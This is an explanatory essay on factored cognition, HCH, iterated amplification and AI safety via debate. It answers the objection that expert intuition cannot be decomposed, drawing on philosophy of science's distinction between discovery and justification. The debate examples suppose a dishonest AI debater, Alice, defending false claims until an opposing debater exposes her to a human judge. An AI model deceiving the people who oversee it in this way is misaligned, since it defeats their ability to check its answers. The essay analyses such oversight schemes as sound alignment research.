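# Discovery versus justification: a reply to the objection that factored cognition cannot capture expert intuition

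## What is factored cognition, and why does expert intuition look like a problem for it?

Factored cognition is a way of tackling hard problems by splitting the thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that whoever does one doesn't need to see the others. The idea is part of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. People often train such systems by judging their answers, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to judge. If people could break hard judgements into easy ones, they might still be able to supervise systems that know more than they do. A long-standing objection is that real expertise can't be split up this way. For example, a great mathematician may see that a formula is right without being able to explain how they know.

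The term "factored cognition" comes from Ought, a research non-profit. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes mechanisms in which reasoning is "broken down (or factored) into many small and mostly independent tasks", and illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. If you had 15 minutes at a computer and had never studied the relevant physics, you probably couldn't answer a question about spontaneously broken supersymmetry. But suppose you could hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. If each copy could use 100 copies of its own, you would have 10,100 assistants doing more than 2,500 hours of work in total, with none working longer than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know which problems such an arrangement could and couldn't solve.

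People now run small versions of factored cognition on language models. One prompt in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) tells a planner to split a problem into subproblems and record which depend on which. The program sends each subproblem to a separate model call, which never sees the whole problem. The prompt also asks for a check on each answer, such as a second, independent attempt that agrees, before any later call may use it.

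### One question, two schemes

HCH and debate are two idealised schemes that use factored cognition. We can illustrate both by asking how many prime numbers there are below 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose that nobody involved has time to do more than add two numbers or test one number for primality.

HCH, a deliberately recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an imaginary tree in which a person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of herself, who can do the same. *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* calls this person Hannah. Hannah can't count the primes below 16 in the time she has, so she asks one copy how many there are from 0 to 7 and another how many there are from 8 to 15. The copy with the upper range doesn't know that anyone is asking about the lower one, or why. She splits her own range into 8 to 11 and 12 to 15 and passes these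 on. After four rounds of splitting, each copy at the bottom has one number, tests it, and answers 1 if it is prime or 0 if it isn't. The copies above add up the answers they receive, and Hannah adds the final 4 and 2 to get 6. This takes sixteen testers and fifteen adders, including Hannah. Hannah and her copies choose every split themselves and no outsider judges the result, so its quality depends on how well each copy does her own last step.

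Nobody can run HCH, since the tree goes on forever unless someone limits its depth. Iterated amplification is a training method meant to approximate it. Developers train a model to imitate Hannah, let Hannah consult that model, train a second model to imitate Hannah with her new helper, and so on. *A guide to iterated amplification and debate* notes that each new model has to reproduce quickly what a slower and larger system did, which it can do only where a quicker method exists. For example, a big enough HCH tree could play perfect chess by looking at every line of play, but a model trained in this way could not.

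Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, works differently. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. One side's gain is the other's loss. Counting primes is one of the paper's examples, and with small numbers the whole game fits in a paragraph.

Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, and Bob disputes it. Alice has to split her seven between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The four is correct, so Bob attacks the three. Alice splits it into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob attacks the two. She says there is one prime among 8 and 9 and one among 10 and 11. Bob picks 8 and 9. Alice then has to claim that 9 is prime, the judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Bob wins. The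 judge has checked only four additions and one number. If Alice had given the correct answer, six, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

The difference grows quickly with the size of the range. For the numbers below 2<sup>40</sup>, the HCH tree needs over a trillion testers, while the debate needs 40 rounds. Both debaters may know the whole argument, and they do all the splitting. The judge sees a single path through the argument and rules on the last step. She never has to work out how to divide the question. At most, she has to judge whether a division she is shown is sound, which here means noticing that two half ranges make up the whole.

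She has reason to trust the parts she never looked at because Bob wanted to win and was free to attack any of them. That reasoning is only as good as Bob's ability to find and expose the lie. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiment can show where this holds.

### Two hypotheses under one name

Prime counting is easy to split into subquestions because anybody can think of cutting a range in half. For most questions worth asking, finding a useful split is a large part of the work.

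The usual statement of the factored cognition hypothesis leaves this out. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave it on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. As he put it, the hypothesis is that any task we care about can be divided into easier subtasks, and those divided again, until a person could do each piece in a day or even a couple of minutes. He called it "totally unclear" whether being an effective CEO divides like that. But he pointed out that the subtasks need not be the obvious ones, such as hiring or metrics. The first could be to ask what a CEO should be thinking about.

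A more careful treatment came from outside Ought. Harth (2020), in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, introduced himself as a single person fresh from a master's degree, and the series of posts that he was introducing separates two hypotheses. They need a little vocabulary. An explanation of a statement *s* is a list of other statements *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>n</sub>, together with the further statement that these jointly imply *s*. (That last item matters, because a critic may accept every fact on the list and still deny that *s* follows.) A debate tree has an answer at its root, and below each statement that needs support it has an explanation of that statement. Its leaves are the statements where the explaining stops. The two versions are then:

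- **For debate:** for every question, there is a debate tree for the correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf.
- **For HCH:** for every question, HCH returns the correct answer.

The debate version is the claim that a suitable tree exists. The HCH version adds that Hannah and her copies find one, starting without the answer and with only a short time each. For example, if you multiply the primes in any finite list and add 1, every prime factor of the result is missing from the list, so there are infinitely many primes. A judge with school mathematics can check this proof line by line. But in HCH somebody has to think of asking how to build a new prime out of old ones, and a person who has never seen the proof may not think of it.

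As a toy example, suppose a true statement has a million possible explanations, and only one is simple enough for a person to verify. If a copy of Hannah has time to look at 100 of them, picked at random, her chance of finding that one is 1 in 10,000. A debater that can search all million will find it and present it to the judge, whose work is the same however many bad explanations there are.

Irving and colleagues see the same advantage in their scheme, debate. In theory, they expect debate and amplification to be about equally powerful, because both correspond to the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time (PSPACE). They treat this as an analogy, not a forecast. They say debate can still work when good subquestions are superhumanly hard to think of, while ordinary amplification relies on a human to supply them. They add that training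 the part of the system that asks questions to catch mistakes by the part that answers them could narrow this gap.

So the HCH version is the more demanding of the two. If HCH gets an answer right by sound steps, the questions and answers passed up and down its tree roughly form a debate tree. But the existence of a debate tree doesn't imply that Hannah would find it, unless her copies try every possible split by brute force.

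### The objection from genius

Shah raised the objection himself a few minutes after stating the hypothesis, though he thought the hypothesis might well be true. His example was Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), the Indian mathematician who produced many results with little or no proof. Shah said that geniuses like Ramanujan get a very hard problem and have the answer immediately. Asked how, they reply that the answer ought to be a continued fraction (a fraction with another fraction inside its denominator, and so on down), that they then asked themselves which one, and that the answer came to them. He was loosely retelling a story about a puzzle over house numbers in a street. He said that this "does not sound very decomposable" and seems to take "magic flashes of intuition". He thought such cases would be the hard ones for factored cognition.

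Shah had a partial answer: a huge tree of people could try a great many possibilities, and it could also discover rules of thumb that work, believe them because they work, and apply them to the problem at hand. Buck Shlegeris, the other guest and then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the first idea. He said you can't answer a mathematical problem by searching through exponentially many options, because a trained model eventually has to do the job, and training can compress a vast human effort only if the effort was vast because it was inefficient. Shah conceded the point about searching over search strategies. But he observed that if a person can solve the problem instantly, some efficient method must exist, and he left open whether training would find it. Shlegeris put the chance of factored cognition "basically working out" at 30 to 50 per cent. Shah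 found that reasonable, and could imagine a day's thought moving his own estimate to anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. These are guesses that two well-informed people made around 2019, and no experiment supports them.

In retrospect, it is odd that both men assumed the system has to come up with Ramanujan's answer. That is the right test for iterated amplification, which they had in mind, but neither asked what would happen if the answer were already available.

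Shah didn't set the objection out in steps. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. Factored cognition can settle a question only if small, mostly independent tasks are enough to settle it.
2. Experts settle some questions by intuition: they reach the right answer and cannot say how.
3. Where the expert cannot say how, nobody can produce the answer in small steps.
4. If nobody can produce an answer in small steps, then small tasks are not enough to settle the question.
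5. So there are questions which experts can settle and factored cognition cannot.

Premise 3 is already doubtful. Ramanujan's inability to report a route doesn't show that there was none, and Shah's partial answer amounts to the hope that a large enough tree would find one. Even if we grant premise 3, premise 4 relies on the word "settle", which can mean two things. In HCH, settling a question means producing the answer from scratch, which makes premise 4 true almost by definition. In a debate, someone has already proposed an answer, and settling the question means checking it.

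An answer that cannot be produced in small steps may still be checkable in small steps. Suppose a calculating prodigy says that 8,051 is 83 times 97 but has no idea how she knows. Three people can check her answer without knowing how she reached it, even though none of them could have spotted the factors at a glance. One multiplies 80 by 97 and gets 7,760, another multiplies 3 by 97 and gets 291, and the third adds the two and gets 8,051.

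To count against debate, the objection needs the stronger premise that some correct expert answers cannot be checked in small steps either. The story about Ramanujan does not support this premise, but the worry is still serious, and Irving and colleagues raise a form of it against their own proposal. A judge can follow an argument about concepts she doesn't understand as long as she can handle them mechanically, by rules. But people constantly reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise, and it is much less clear how a debate about those concepts would go. Even the judge's last step may be a single mental act, with no smaller steps that she could show to anyone else.

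Defenders of factored cognition can still concede that nobody will ever break Ramanujan's flash of insight into small tasks. Debate requires only that a tree of reasons supports his answer and that a judge can check every leaf. The debaters may find that tree by any means they like.

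## What do philosophers mean by separating discovery from justification?

Letting the debaters find their tree by any means they like relies on an old idea in the philosophy of science that how someone came to think of a claim is a separate question from whether to accept it. Philosophers use "context of discovery" for the process by which someone thought of the claim, and "context of justification" for the reasons that show whether it deserves acceptance, whatever its origin. But they have used these two terms for at least half a dozen different distinctions, some of which look mistaken, so it matters which one the reply to the Ramanujan objection relies on.

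### Before the terms existed

Many early writers on scientific method didn't separate discovery from justification. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton wanted procedures that would both produce knowledge and justify it, so that you established a proposition by deriving it properly from observations. Others, such as Christiaan Huygens, thought you established a proposition by comparing its consequences with observations. *Values in Science* (Aufrecht 2010) summarises a history of this dispute by the philosopher Larry Laudan. Testing by consequences was the minority view in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, partly because it can't give certainty, since a theory nobody has thought of might make the same predictions. It became more attractive once people accepted that deriving theories from observations can't give certainty either. It also suits complicated theories better. A rule might take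 you from observations of a few heated gases to "all gases expand when heated", but it's hard to imagine a rule that takes you to a whole theory of what gases are made of.

If a theory is judged only by its consequences, it no longer matters where it came from. In 1840, William Whewell was among the first to clearly separate the moment of insight from the work that follows it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, he divided discovery into a "happy thought", binding known facts together under the new conception, and verifying the result. He thought nobody could teach the happy thought, though it comes only to a prepared mind. He compared the fact that sets it off to the spark that discharges a gun "already loaded and pointed". Whewell counted all three parts as discovery, but later writers often used the word for the happy thought alone, and some of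 the disagreements that followed were partly about what the word covers.

The astronomer John Herschel wrote in 1830 that scientists needn't be fussy about how they reach a general fact, provided they verify it carefully afterwards. In 1879 the logician Gottlob Frege similarly distinguished the question of how we arrived at a proposition, which may have a different answer for each person, from what gives it its most secure foundation.

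### Popper and Reichenbach

Karl Popper drew the distinction more sharply in a book he published in German in 1934. In *The Problem of Induction* (Popper, 1959), an extract from the English edition, he held that the act of thinking up a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor allows it. How a new idea occurs to someone, whether it is a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a question for psychology. Logic applies only once someone has proposed the idea. We can then check whether it contradicts itself, deduce predictions from it, and test them. If any prediction fails, the theory is false; otherwise it has passed for the time being.

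The two terms come from Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher in exile from Germany. The idea was much older, as Richardson notes in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, but Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938) did a lot to make it standard. Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps, so no theory of knowledge can be logically complete and also describe that thinking accurately. He proposed that philosophers study a substitute, which he called a "rational reconstruction", a term he borrowed from Rudolf Carnap. A rational reconstruction keeps the thinker's starting point and conclusion but replaces the steps she took between them with ones that can stand up to scrutiny. His example was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how she presents it in print. He added that it is never a fair objection to such a reconstruction that actual thinking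 doesn't conform to it.

A debater who builds a tree of reasons is doing something similar, and on Reichenbach's view "Ramanujan didn't think like that" would be no objection to the tree. The debater has more freedom than Reichenbach allowed, because Reichenbach's reconstructions must start and end where the real thinking did, while a debate tree only has to reach the same conclusion. In this respect debate is closer to Popper, who refused to reconstruct the path to an inspiration and would use the term "rational reconstruction" only for the tests that come afterwards.

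A reconstruction can still be unsound. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach’s Contexts*, points out that for Reichenbach a reconstruction may itself contain logical errors, and that criticising it is a separate task. Dupuis-Mc Donald (2017), in *La distinction du contexte de découverte et du contexte de justification*, similarly objects that presenting a theory does not justify it, since people can present very implausible theories. Schiemann, in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts*, also observes that an attempt at reconstruction fails if no logical route connects the thinker's starting point to her conclusion.

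### Kekulé's snakes

August Kekulé's dream of the benzene ring is the stock example of a discovery whose origin seems irrelevant. A benzene molecule has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, and in the early 1860s nobody knew how they fit together. Kekulé said that he was dozing by his fire in Ghent when he saw long rows of atoms twisting like snakes, and one seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out the consequences. If the dream happened as he described, it was probably in early 1862. Rocke, in *It Began with a Daydream*, compares the story with what chemists knew at the time.

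The accepted rules for how many bonds each atom forms allow more than 200 structures with benzene's formula. The difficulty was defending one of them against the others, and in 1862 nobody could have defended the ring. Chemists believed that benzene came in two forms and that it had a close relative with only five carbon atoms. Neither belief fitted a six-carbon ring, but research in 1863 and 1864 showed that both were wrong. By 1864 it seemed that replacing one of benzene's hydrogens with something else always gave a single compound, while replacing two generally gave three different ones.

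You can check that a symmetrical ring fits these numbers. All six positions are alike, so a single replacement gives the same compound wherever it goes. Two replacements can be adjacent, separated by one carbon, or opposite each other, which gives three compounds. In an open chain, the ends differ from the middle, so even a single replacement should give more than one compound.

The snake plays no part in this argument, and Kekulé didn't mention it when he announced the structure in 1865. The dream also didn't reveal a weakness in the theory. Kekulé's ring had alternating single and double bonds, so two neighbouring carbons could have either kind of bond between them. That implied two slightly different versions of the side-by-side compound, which didn't match the symmetry that the chemistry seemed to require. In 1872 he suggested that the single and double bonds rapidly change places. *August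 Kekulé* (Hafner, 1979) quotes his advice that chemists should learn to dream but should examine their dreams carefully before publishing them.

The dream may never have happened. Kekulé described it in public in 1890, at a celebration in his honour, nearly three decades after the supposed event. Ball (2015), in *chemistry in soft focus*, reports the suspicion of the chemist John Wotiz, who remarked that a dream doesn't need footnotes. Other chemists had proposed ring-shaped molecules before 1865, and one scholar has accused Kekulé of inventing the story to take credit away from them. Rocke is inclined to believe Kekulé, because by 1890 nobody was disputing his priority, so he had no need to take credit from rivals, and because his audience took the story seriously. But Rocke accepts that nobody can document a private mental event, and that Kekulé's memory may have misled him even if he was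 sincere.

This dispute doesn't affect the case for the structure of benzene, because the argument from counting compounds is just as good even if Kekulé made the whole story up for the party.

### Several distinctions in one

The benzene case makes the separation look obvious, partly because so many differences line up in it. The idea came years before the evidence, it came in a strange way, and no method produced it. Other cases are less tidy. In 1987 the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene published what Aufrecht calls the most authoritative paper on the subject, in which she counts seven versions of the distinction. Some of them are mainly about which university department should study what. Four claims bear on factored cognition:

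- The timing claim: someone has an idea first, and the justifying comes afterwards.
- The process claim: having ideas and justifying them are separate kinds of activity. One depends on the thinker's psychology and circumstances, while the other follows standards of good reasoning.
- The logic claim: there are rules for justifying an idea, but none for having one.
- The two-questions claim: describing how someone came to accept an idea is a different task from judging whether the idea is justified.

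You can accept any of these claims without accepting all of them. For example, a chemist might get a new idea halfway through testing an old one, which would count against the timing claim but not the two-questions claim.

Hoyningen-Huene returned to the subject in 2006 in *Context of Discovery Versus Context of Justification and Thomas Kuhn*. He argued that the two-questions claim is the core of the distinction and that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody in the debate had ever attacked it. Aufrecht replies that it isn't what Reichenbach meant. On her reading, Reichenbach was contrasting a description of the thinking as it happened with a description of the tidied-up argument, and he left most of the judging for later. Her reading fits his text well, but it is about what people meant by the terms, and she agrees that it gives no reason to reject the simpler version.

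### Hanson, Kuhn and the historians

The claim that discovery ends before justification begins has held up worst under criticism. Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book on scientific revolutions set off much of that criticism, used the example of oxygen. It was discovered sometime between 1774 and 1777, but he thought it impossible to say exactly when or by whom. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley each obtained the gas by heating solids, but Scheele didn't publish his work until after 1777, and Priestley didn't recognise his gas as a new kind. Antoine Lavoisier presented an oxygen theory of combustion in 1777, but he still thought of oxygen as a "principle of acidity" rather than a chemical element. There is no clear moment in this history when discovery stopped and justification began.

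Historians and philosophers have made the same kind of case against the process claim. Theodore Arabatzis, among others, argues that scientists generate, test and justify ideas at the same time, so you can't separate these activities. Even Kekulé said he began working out the consequences of his idea the same night he had it.

These criticisms seem right, but they don't affect the two-questions claim. We can still ask how well the evidence supported what Lavoisier was saying in 1777, or what anyone else was saying at any other time. Schiemann says we can ask about validity at every stage of an idea's development. He thinks "contexts" was the wrong word because origin and validity are two aspects of every piece of knowledge, not two places where different things happen.

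Norwood Hanson argued in the late 1950s that there is a logic of discovery after all. When we come across surprising facts that a certain kind of hypothesis would make unsurprising, he said, we have good reason to work out a hypothesis of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections. This pattern of reasoning is too permissive, since many hypotheses would explain the same facts. Hanson's account of how Johannes Kepler found the elliptical orbit of Mars also turned out to be poor history. And the pattern starts with someone who already has a kind of hypothesis in mind, so it can't explain how they came up with it.

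Researchers in artificial intelligence had more success with rules of thumb. A program called BACON, from around 1980, looked for regularities in data and reproduced Kepler's third law, which relates the time a planet takes to go round the sun to the size of its orbit. Another rule of thumb from the same research resembles factored cognition. It is to divide the problem into subproblems and begin with the one that has the fewest unknowns. People still had to choose the data for such programs and the form of law to look for. So the logic claim is too strong if it means that nothing systematic can help with discovery, although even its critics agree that no recipe guarantees a new idea. Any progress on discovery would help HCH, because Hannah and her copies have to find the answer themselves.

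Kuhn attacked the other half of the logic claim by denying that scientists have a set of rules they could follow to test a finished theory. This is a much greater threat to factored cognition than the snake example. If evaluating a theory takes trained judgement that nobody can write down as rules, then the judgement may not divide into small tasks, even when everyone agrees to ignore where the theory came from. Hoyningen-Huene reads Kuhn as rejecting a sharp split between logical and empirical factors but keeping the difference between describing and evaluating. That reading preserves the two-questions claim, but it doesn't show that anybody can do the evaluating in small steps.

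### Deciding what to pursue

Between having an idea and accepting it, someone has to decide whether it's worth working on. Laudan proposed treating this as a third context, the context of pursuit. A good reason to pursue an idea is a reason to think it promising, which can fall well short of a reason to think it true. Hanson's pattern is more convincing as a reason for pursuit, since it supports roughly the conclusion "we should work this out."

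In 1862 Kekulé had reason to keep the idea of the ring in mind but no good reason to believe it. In April 1865, a few months after publishing the theory, he wrote to his friend Adolf Baeyer that it was an inexhaustible treasure trove and that students in need of dissertation topics would find plenty there. A chemist who doubted the ring could still have found that a persuasive reason to work on it, because testing the theory would teach her something whether or not it was true.

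Some philosophers count pursuit as an early part of justification, and others as a late part of discovery, rather than giving it a context of its own. The label doesn't matter much for factored cognition, but someone has to decide which ideas to pursue. In HCH, Hannah's copies decide, and in a debate, the debaters do. Someone also has to choose which claims are worth debating. An expert's hunch could be very useful for that choice, even where it would be a poor reason to believe the claim.

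### When the origin is evidence

Rejecting the benzene ring because it came from a dream would commit the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Accepting the ring because the idea felt like a revelation would be the same mistake.

But a claim's origin sometimes bears on whether to believe it. You believe a thermometer's reading because of how the thermometer produces it, and you stop believing it if you learn that someone has been holding the thermometer over a candle. Similarly, the only evidence for Kekulé's dream is his word, so Rocke, in defending the story, rightly asks when Kekulé told it, to whom, and whether he had a motive to lie. Schiemann makes the general point that separating origin from validity doesn't prevent anyone from citing a claim's origin as a reason to accept it. An expert's record of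 being right can be such a reason.

Knowing where a claim came from can also help a checker decide where to look. Aufrecht mentions primatologists who went into the field expecting aggressive males and passive females. Their expectations don't make their reports false, but a checker who knows about them has a reason to ask what the females were doing while the observers watched the males.

In all these cases the checker uses some facts about the source but doesn't have to repeat what went on inside it. For example, you can test a thermometer against another one without tracking the mercury inside it, or assess Kekulé's honesty without having his dream.

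### What the reply relies on

The reply about factored cognition needs a little more than Hoyningen-Huene's core. Two questions can be different even when answering one requires the answer to the other. What a film cost and whether it made a profit are different questions, but nobody can work out the profit without knowing the cost. Hoyningen-Huene deliberately leaves open whether evaluating a discovery requires historical information. A defender of the reply must also say that someone can evaluate a claim without retracing the thinking that led to it.

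The benzene case supports that stronger claim, and so does some work by philosophers who wanted to bring discovery back into philosophy of science. Thomas Nickles argued that one way to justify a claim is to show how researchers could have reached it from results they had already established. Few kinds of justification come closer to retelling a discovery, but Nickles didn't require that anyone had actually reached the claim that way.

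The defender can give up most of the rest. She can agree with Kuhn that nobody can date the discovery of oxygen, and with Arabatzis that scientists test ideas while they are having them. She doesn't need the logic claim's denial that there are rules for having ideas, because a debate works just as well whether the debaters found their argument by rule or by luck. She can also admit that a claim's origin is sometimes evidence for it, as long as the judge can assess that evidence too.

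However, there may be no other route to the answer, even if we are free to ignore the expert's. If two debaters had argued about benzene in 1862, the one defending the ring would have lost, because two findings that chemists then accepted ruled it out. No way of dividing up the question would have helped until chemists had corrected those findings in the laboratory.

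## How does the reply work, and which schemes can use it?

The reply to the Ramanujan objection combines the difference between finding a claim and evaluating it with a point about what factored cognition is for. It goes like this:

1. Cases of expert intuition show, at most, that nobody can find certain insights in small steps.
2. The scheme only has to decide whether a claim is right, once somebody has put it forward.
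3. If the claim is right, it has a justification that splits into steps the checker can judge.
4. So cases of expert intuition don't show that the scheme will fail.

The argument answers only this objection, so a scheme could still fail for other reasons, such as debaters overlooking each other's mistakes. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is too strong as a general claim, because nobody knows that every correct expert judgement has a justification of this kind. The premise is much more plausible for mathematics, where people expect a true formula to have a proof. The argument also has a gap, because even if premise 3 is true and a justification exists, the checker can't use it until somebody has found it and shown it to her.

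Two writers on AI alignment came close to making this reply. One of them, Alex Zhu, used Ramanujan as a problem case for HCH because he couldn't see how breaking reasoning down into words would reproduce the intuitions behind Ramanujan's results. But he granted that such reasoning would be good enough to verify the results, and he noted that later mathematicians had verified most of them. He was still worried because he thought HCH needed epistemic dominance (roughly, knowing everything relevant that the system it oversees knows). That requires more than being able to check the system's claims.

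Harth made the more general point that understanding arguments seems to take only a bounded set of skills, while deriving them doesn't. If he is right, a judge who has learned those skills won't need new ones as the arguments get harder. He appealed to formal logic, where a short list of rules is enough to write out every proof, and to the common experience of following a proof you couldn't have come up with. This is good evidence about mathematics but weaker evidence about medicine or management, where nobody has such a list of rules.

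### A proof in seven claims

Harth's main example is a textbook exercise in linear algebra, in which the student has to prove that T<sup>2</sup> + T + I is not nilpotent for any operator T on R<sup>7</sup>.

R<sup>7</sup> is the set of all lists of seven real numbers, which are called vectors. An operator turns vectors into vectors, and adding vectors or multiplying them by a number gives the same result before or after applying it. T<sup>2</sup> means applying T twice, and I leaves every vector unchanged. To apply T<sup>2</sup> + T + I to a vector, you apply T<sup>2</sup>, T and I to it separately and add the results. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into the zero vector, a list of seven zeros.

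The proof finds a vector that never turns into zero. An eigenvector of T is a nonzero vector that T multiplies by some number, called its eigenvalue. Here is Harth's proof as a list of claims for a debate, with two small corrections.

| Claim | What the judge needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| 1. T has a real eigenvalue λ with a nonzero eigenvector v. | A theorem to look up |
| 2. (T<sup>2</sup> + T + I)v = (λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1)v. | The meaning of "operator" and "eigenvector" |
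| 3. λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)<sup>2</sup> + ¾. | School algebra |
| 4. Call this number α. Then α > 0. | School algebra |
| 5. Claims 1–4 imply that (T<sup>2</sup> + T + I)v = αv, which isn't the zero vector. | Substitution |
| 6. Claim 5 implies that (T<sup>2</sup> + T + I)<sup>k</sup>v = α<sup>k</sup>v, which isn't the zero vector, for every positive whole number k. | School algebra and one rule about operators |
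| 7. Claims 1–6 imply that T<sup>2</sup> + T + I isn't nilpotent. | The meaning of "nilpotent" |

A judge can check claim 3 by multiplying out the bracket, which gives λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + ¼, and adding ¾. For claim 4 she only has to remember that the square of a real number is never negative, so α is at least ¾. She can do both without knowing what λ has to do with operators. Claim 6 is that each further application multiplies the vector by α again, which she can accept once she knows that a number can be moved outside an operator. For claim 1 she looks up the theorem that every operator on a real space with an odd number of dimensions has an eigenvalue, and notices that 7 is odd. She doesn't have to know why the theorem is true. Only claims 2 and 7 require someone to explain the concepts of the field, and even claim 2 is short once she has the definitions, because T multiplies v by λ, T<sup>2</sup>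 multiplies it by λ<sup>2</sup>, and I multiplies it by 1.

The corrections are to claims 5 and 6. Harth wrote that αv and α<sup>k</sup>v are greater than zero, but these are vectors, and a vector such as (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) is neither greater nor less than zero. The proof only needs them to be nonzero. That depends on v being nonzero, so claim 5 must also rely on claim 1, which Harth left out. The error doesn't invalidate the proof, but an opposing debater could have pointed it out, and a judge who had never taken a linear algebra course could have agreed.

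Suppose a dishonest Alice says the same thing about R<sup>6</sup> and offers the same proof. Most of her steps are still valid, so Bob attacks claim 1. The judge looks up the theorem and sees that it covers only odd dimensions. Bob can also give a counterexample. Treat the six coordinates of a vector as three points in a plane, and let T rotate each point by 120 degrees about the origin. A point and its two rotated copies form an equilateral triangle centered on the origin, so they add up to zero. Applying T<sup>2</sup> + T + I once therefore turns every vector into zero.

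Harth thought he could improve on the list by grouping claims 2 to 4 (and the equation in claim 5) under a single statement, that some positive number α satisfies (T<sup>2</sup> + T + I)v = αv. Bob can then doubt either that such a number exists or that it solves the exercise. The judge only has to examine the part he doubts, which is either Alice's construction of the number or her reason why it solves the exercise, rather than the whole argument.

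The same exercise shows why finding a proof can be harder than checking it. The number 7 matters only because it is odd, and Harth remarked that it could just as well have been 1,439,995. A student looking for a proof may waste an afternoon trying to work out what is special about seven dimensions, which a judge with the finished proof has no reason to do.

### Longer and looser arguments

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says a certain lemma is the first mistake. Bob answers that it follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until they disagree about a single inference. That inference may still be full of unfamiliar words. In one of their examples, the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the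 free functor is unique. You can accept the last step without knowing what any of this means, just as you can accept that a town has one mayor if the mayor is the baker's husband, the town has one baker, and she has one husband.

Some arguments, such as long calculations, can be split even though each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues would halve the calculation repeatedly, as in the prime-counting debate, with Alice stating the result at each midpoint. About 20 rounds reduce a million-step calculation to a single step for the judge to check. Alice and Bob must be able to name a definite intermediate result, so the version for simulations doesn't work if the simulation involves chance.

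One bad step is also enough to invalidate a proof. Many everyday arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence, and the conclusion may still hold if one of them is wrong. If a doctor has five reasons to suspect an infection, refuting one doesn't show that the patient is well. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They think experiments are necessary before anyone can trust such debates, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. So premise 3 is better supported for Ramanujan's formulas than for a doctor's hunch, even if the doctor can list her reasons.

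### Who supplies the argument?

In debate, the AI debaters have to find the argument. Irving and colleagues emphasise that debate puts no restriction on how the debaters work internally. They compare debate to Go. If AlphaZero, a program that learned to play far better than people, recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether the move is good. But she can ask another copy of the program for its best answer to the move, then for an answer to that, and so on until the game ends and she can count the score. Nothing inside AlphaZero's neural network has to resemble this sequence of moves and replies. Similarly, a debater could have something very like Ramanujan's intuition, as long as it could also defend its conclusions.

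The game that the novice watches is evidence about the move if both sides play well. It doesn't prove that the move was best, because that would depend on every possible continuation. Debate similarly relies on both debaters to argue well.

Irving and colleagues say that after training, the debater's opening answer is enough, so people could use the system without running a debate. The user would then receive a claim without a supporting argument, much as Ramanujan's readers did. Her reason for trusting it would be that training had rewarded the system for answers it could defend.

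A debater who has the right answer but no argument for it may lose under either of two rules. In the idealised debate that Harth analysed, the debater who gives the answer wins only if the judge becomes very confident that the final statement is true. If the judge is 80 per cent confident, the other side wins. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. It is probably worth rejecting some true claims to avoid accepting false ones, but this means that debate captures an expert's intuition only to the extent that somebody can find reasons for it.

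A scheme can also use factored cognition only for grading. An AI gives an answer with an argument, and a tree of people evaluates the argument by splitting the evaluation into small tasks. For the proof about R<sup>7</sup>, seven people could check one claim each. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes how its experiments changed from breaking down tasks to breaking down evaluation. In the later experiments, participants evaluated experts' work. Ought (2020) applied this to arguments laid out as trees of claims, so participants already had an argument to evaluate.

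The reply works for grading if the AI supplies the argument. If the AI gives only the answer "no such operator exists", the graders have to find a proof themselves, which puts them back in Hannah's position. Even with an argument, they have no Bob to tell them where to look. To be certain about a million-step calculation, they may have to check every step, and they have to work out how to divide any step that is too big to check. So grading leaves people with more to find than debate does, but much less than a tree that starts from the bare question.

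Premise 2 of the reply is false for HCH because nobody has put forward a claim for HCH to check, so the objection from genius still applies. Harth summarised the difference by describing ideal debate as roughly HCH with a "decomposition oracle", an imaginary helper that always tells each copy of Hannah the best way to split her question.

### The alternating problem

To explain why Hannah would struggle without such a helper, Harth compared her to a single person who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years, while Hannah has perhaps an hour. Both break the problem into parts, though the person with a hundred years does so within one head, so this isn't the difference between them. People break problems into parts whenever they think about something for a while. If you multiply 12 by 17 in your head, for example, you will probably work out 10 times 17, then 2 times 17, and then add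 the results.

She can also alternate between asking and answering millions of times. Hannah gets much better answers, since whole trees of copies work on them, but she has only an hour to ask questions and take in the replies. Harth called this the alternating problem.

It matters because good questions often depend on the answers to earlier ones. One of Harth's examples is a chess player who studies several lines of play and realises that her opponent's bishop could trap her queen in most of them. She then asks how to deal with the bishop, which is an excellent question that she couldn't have asked before studying those lines.

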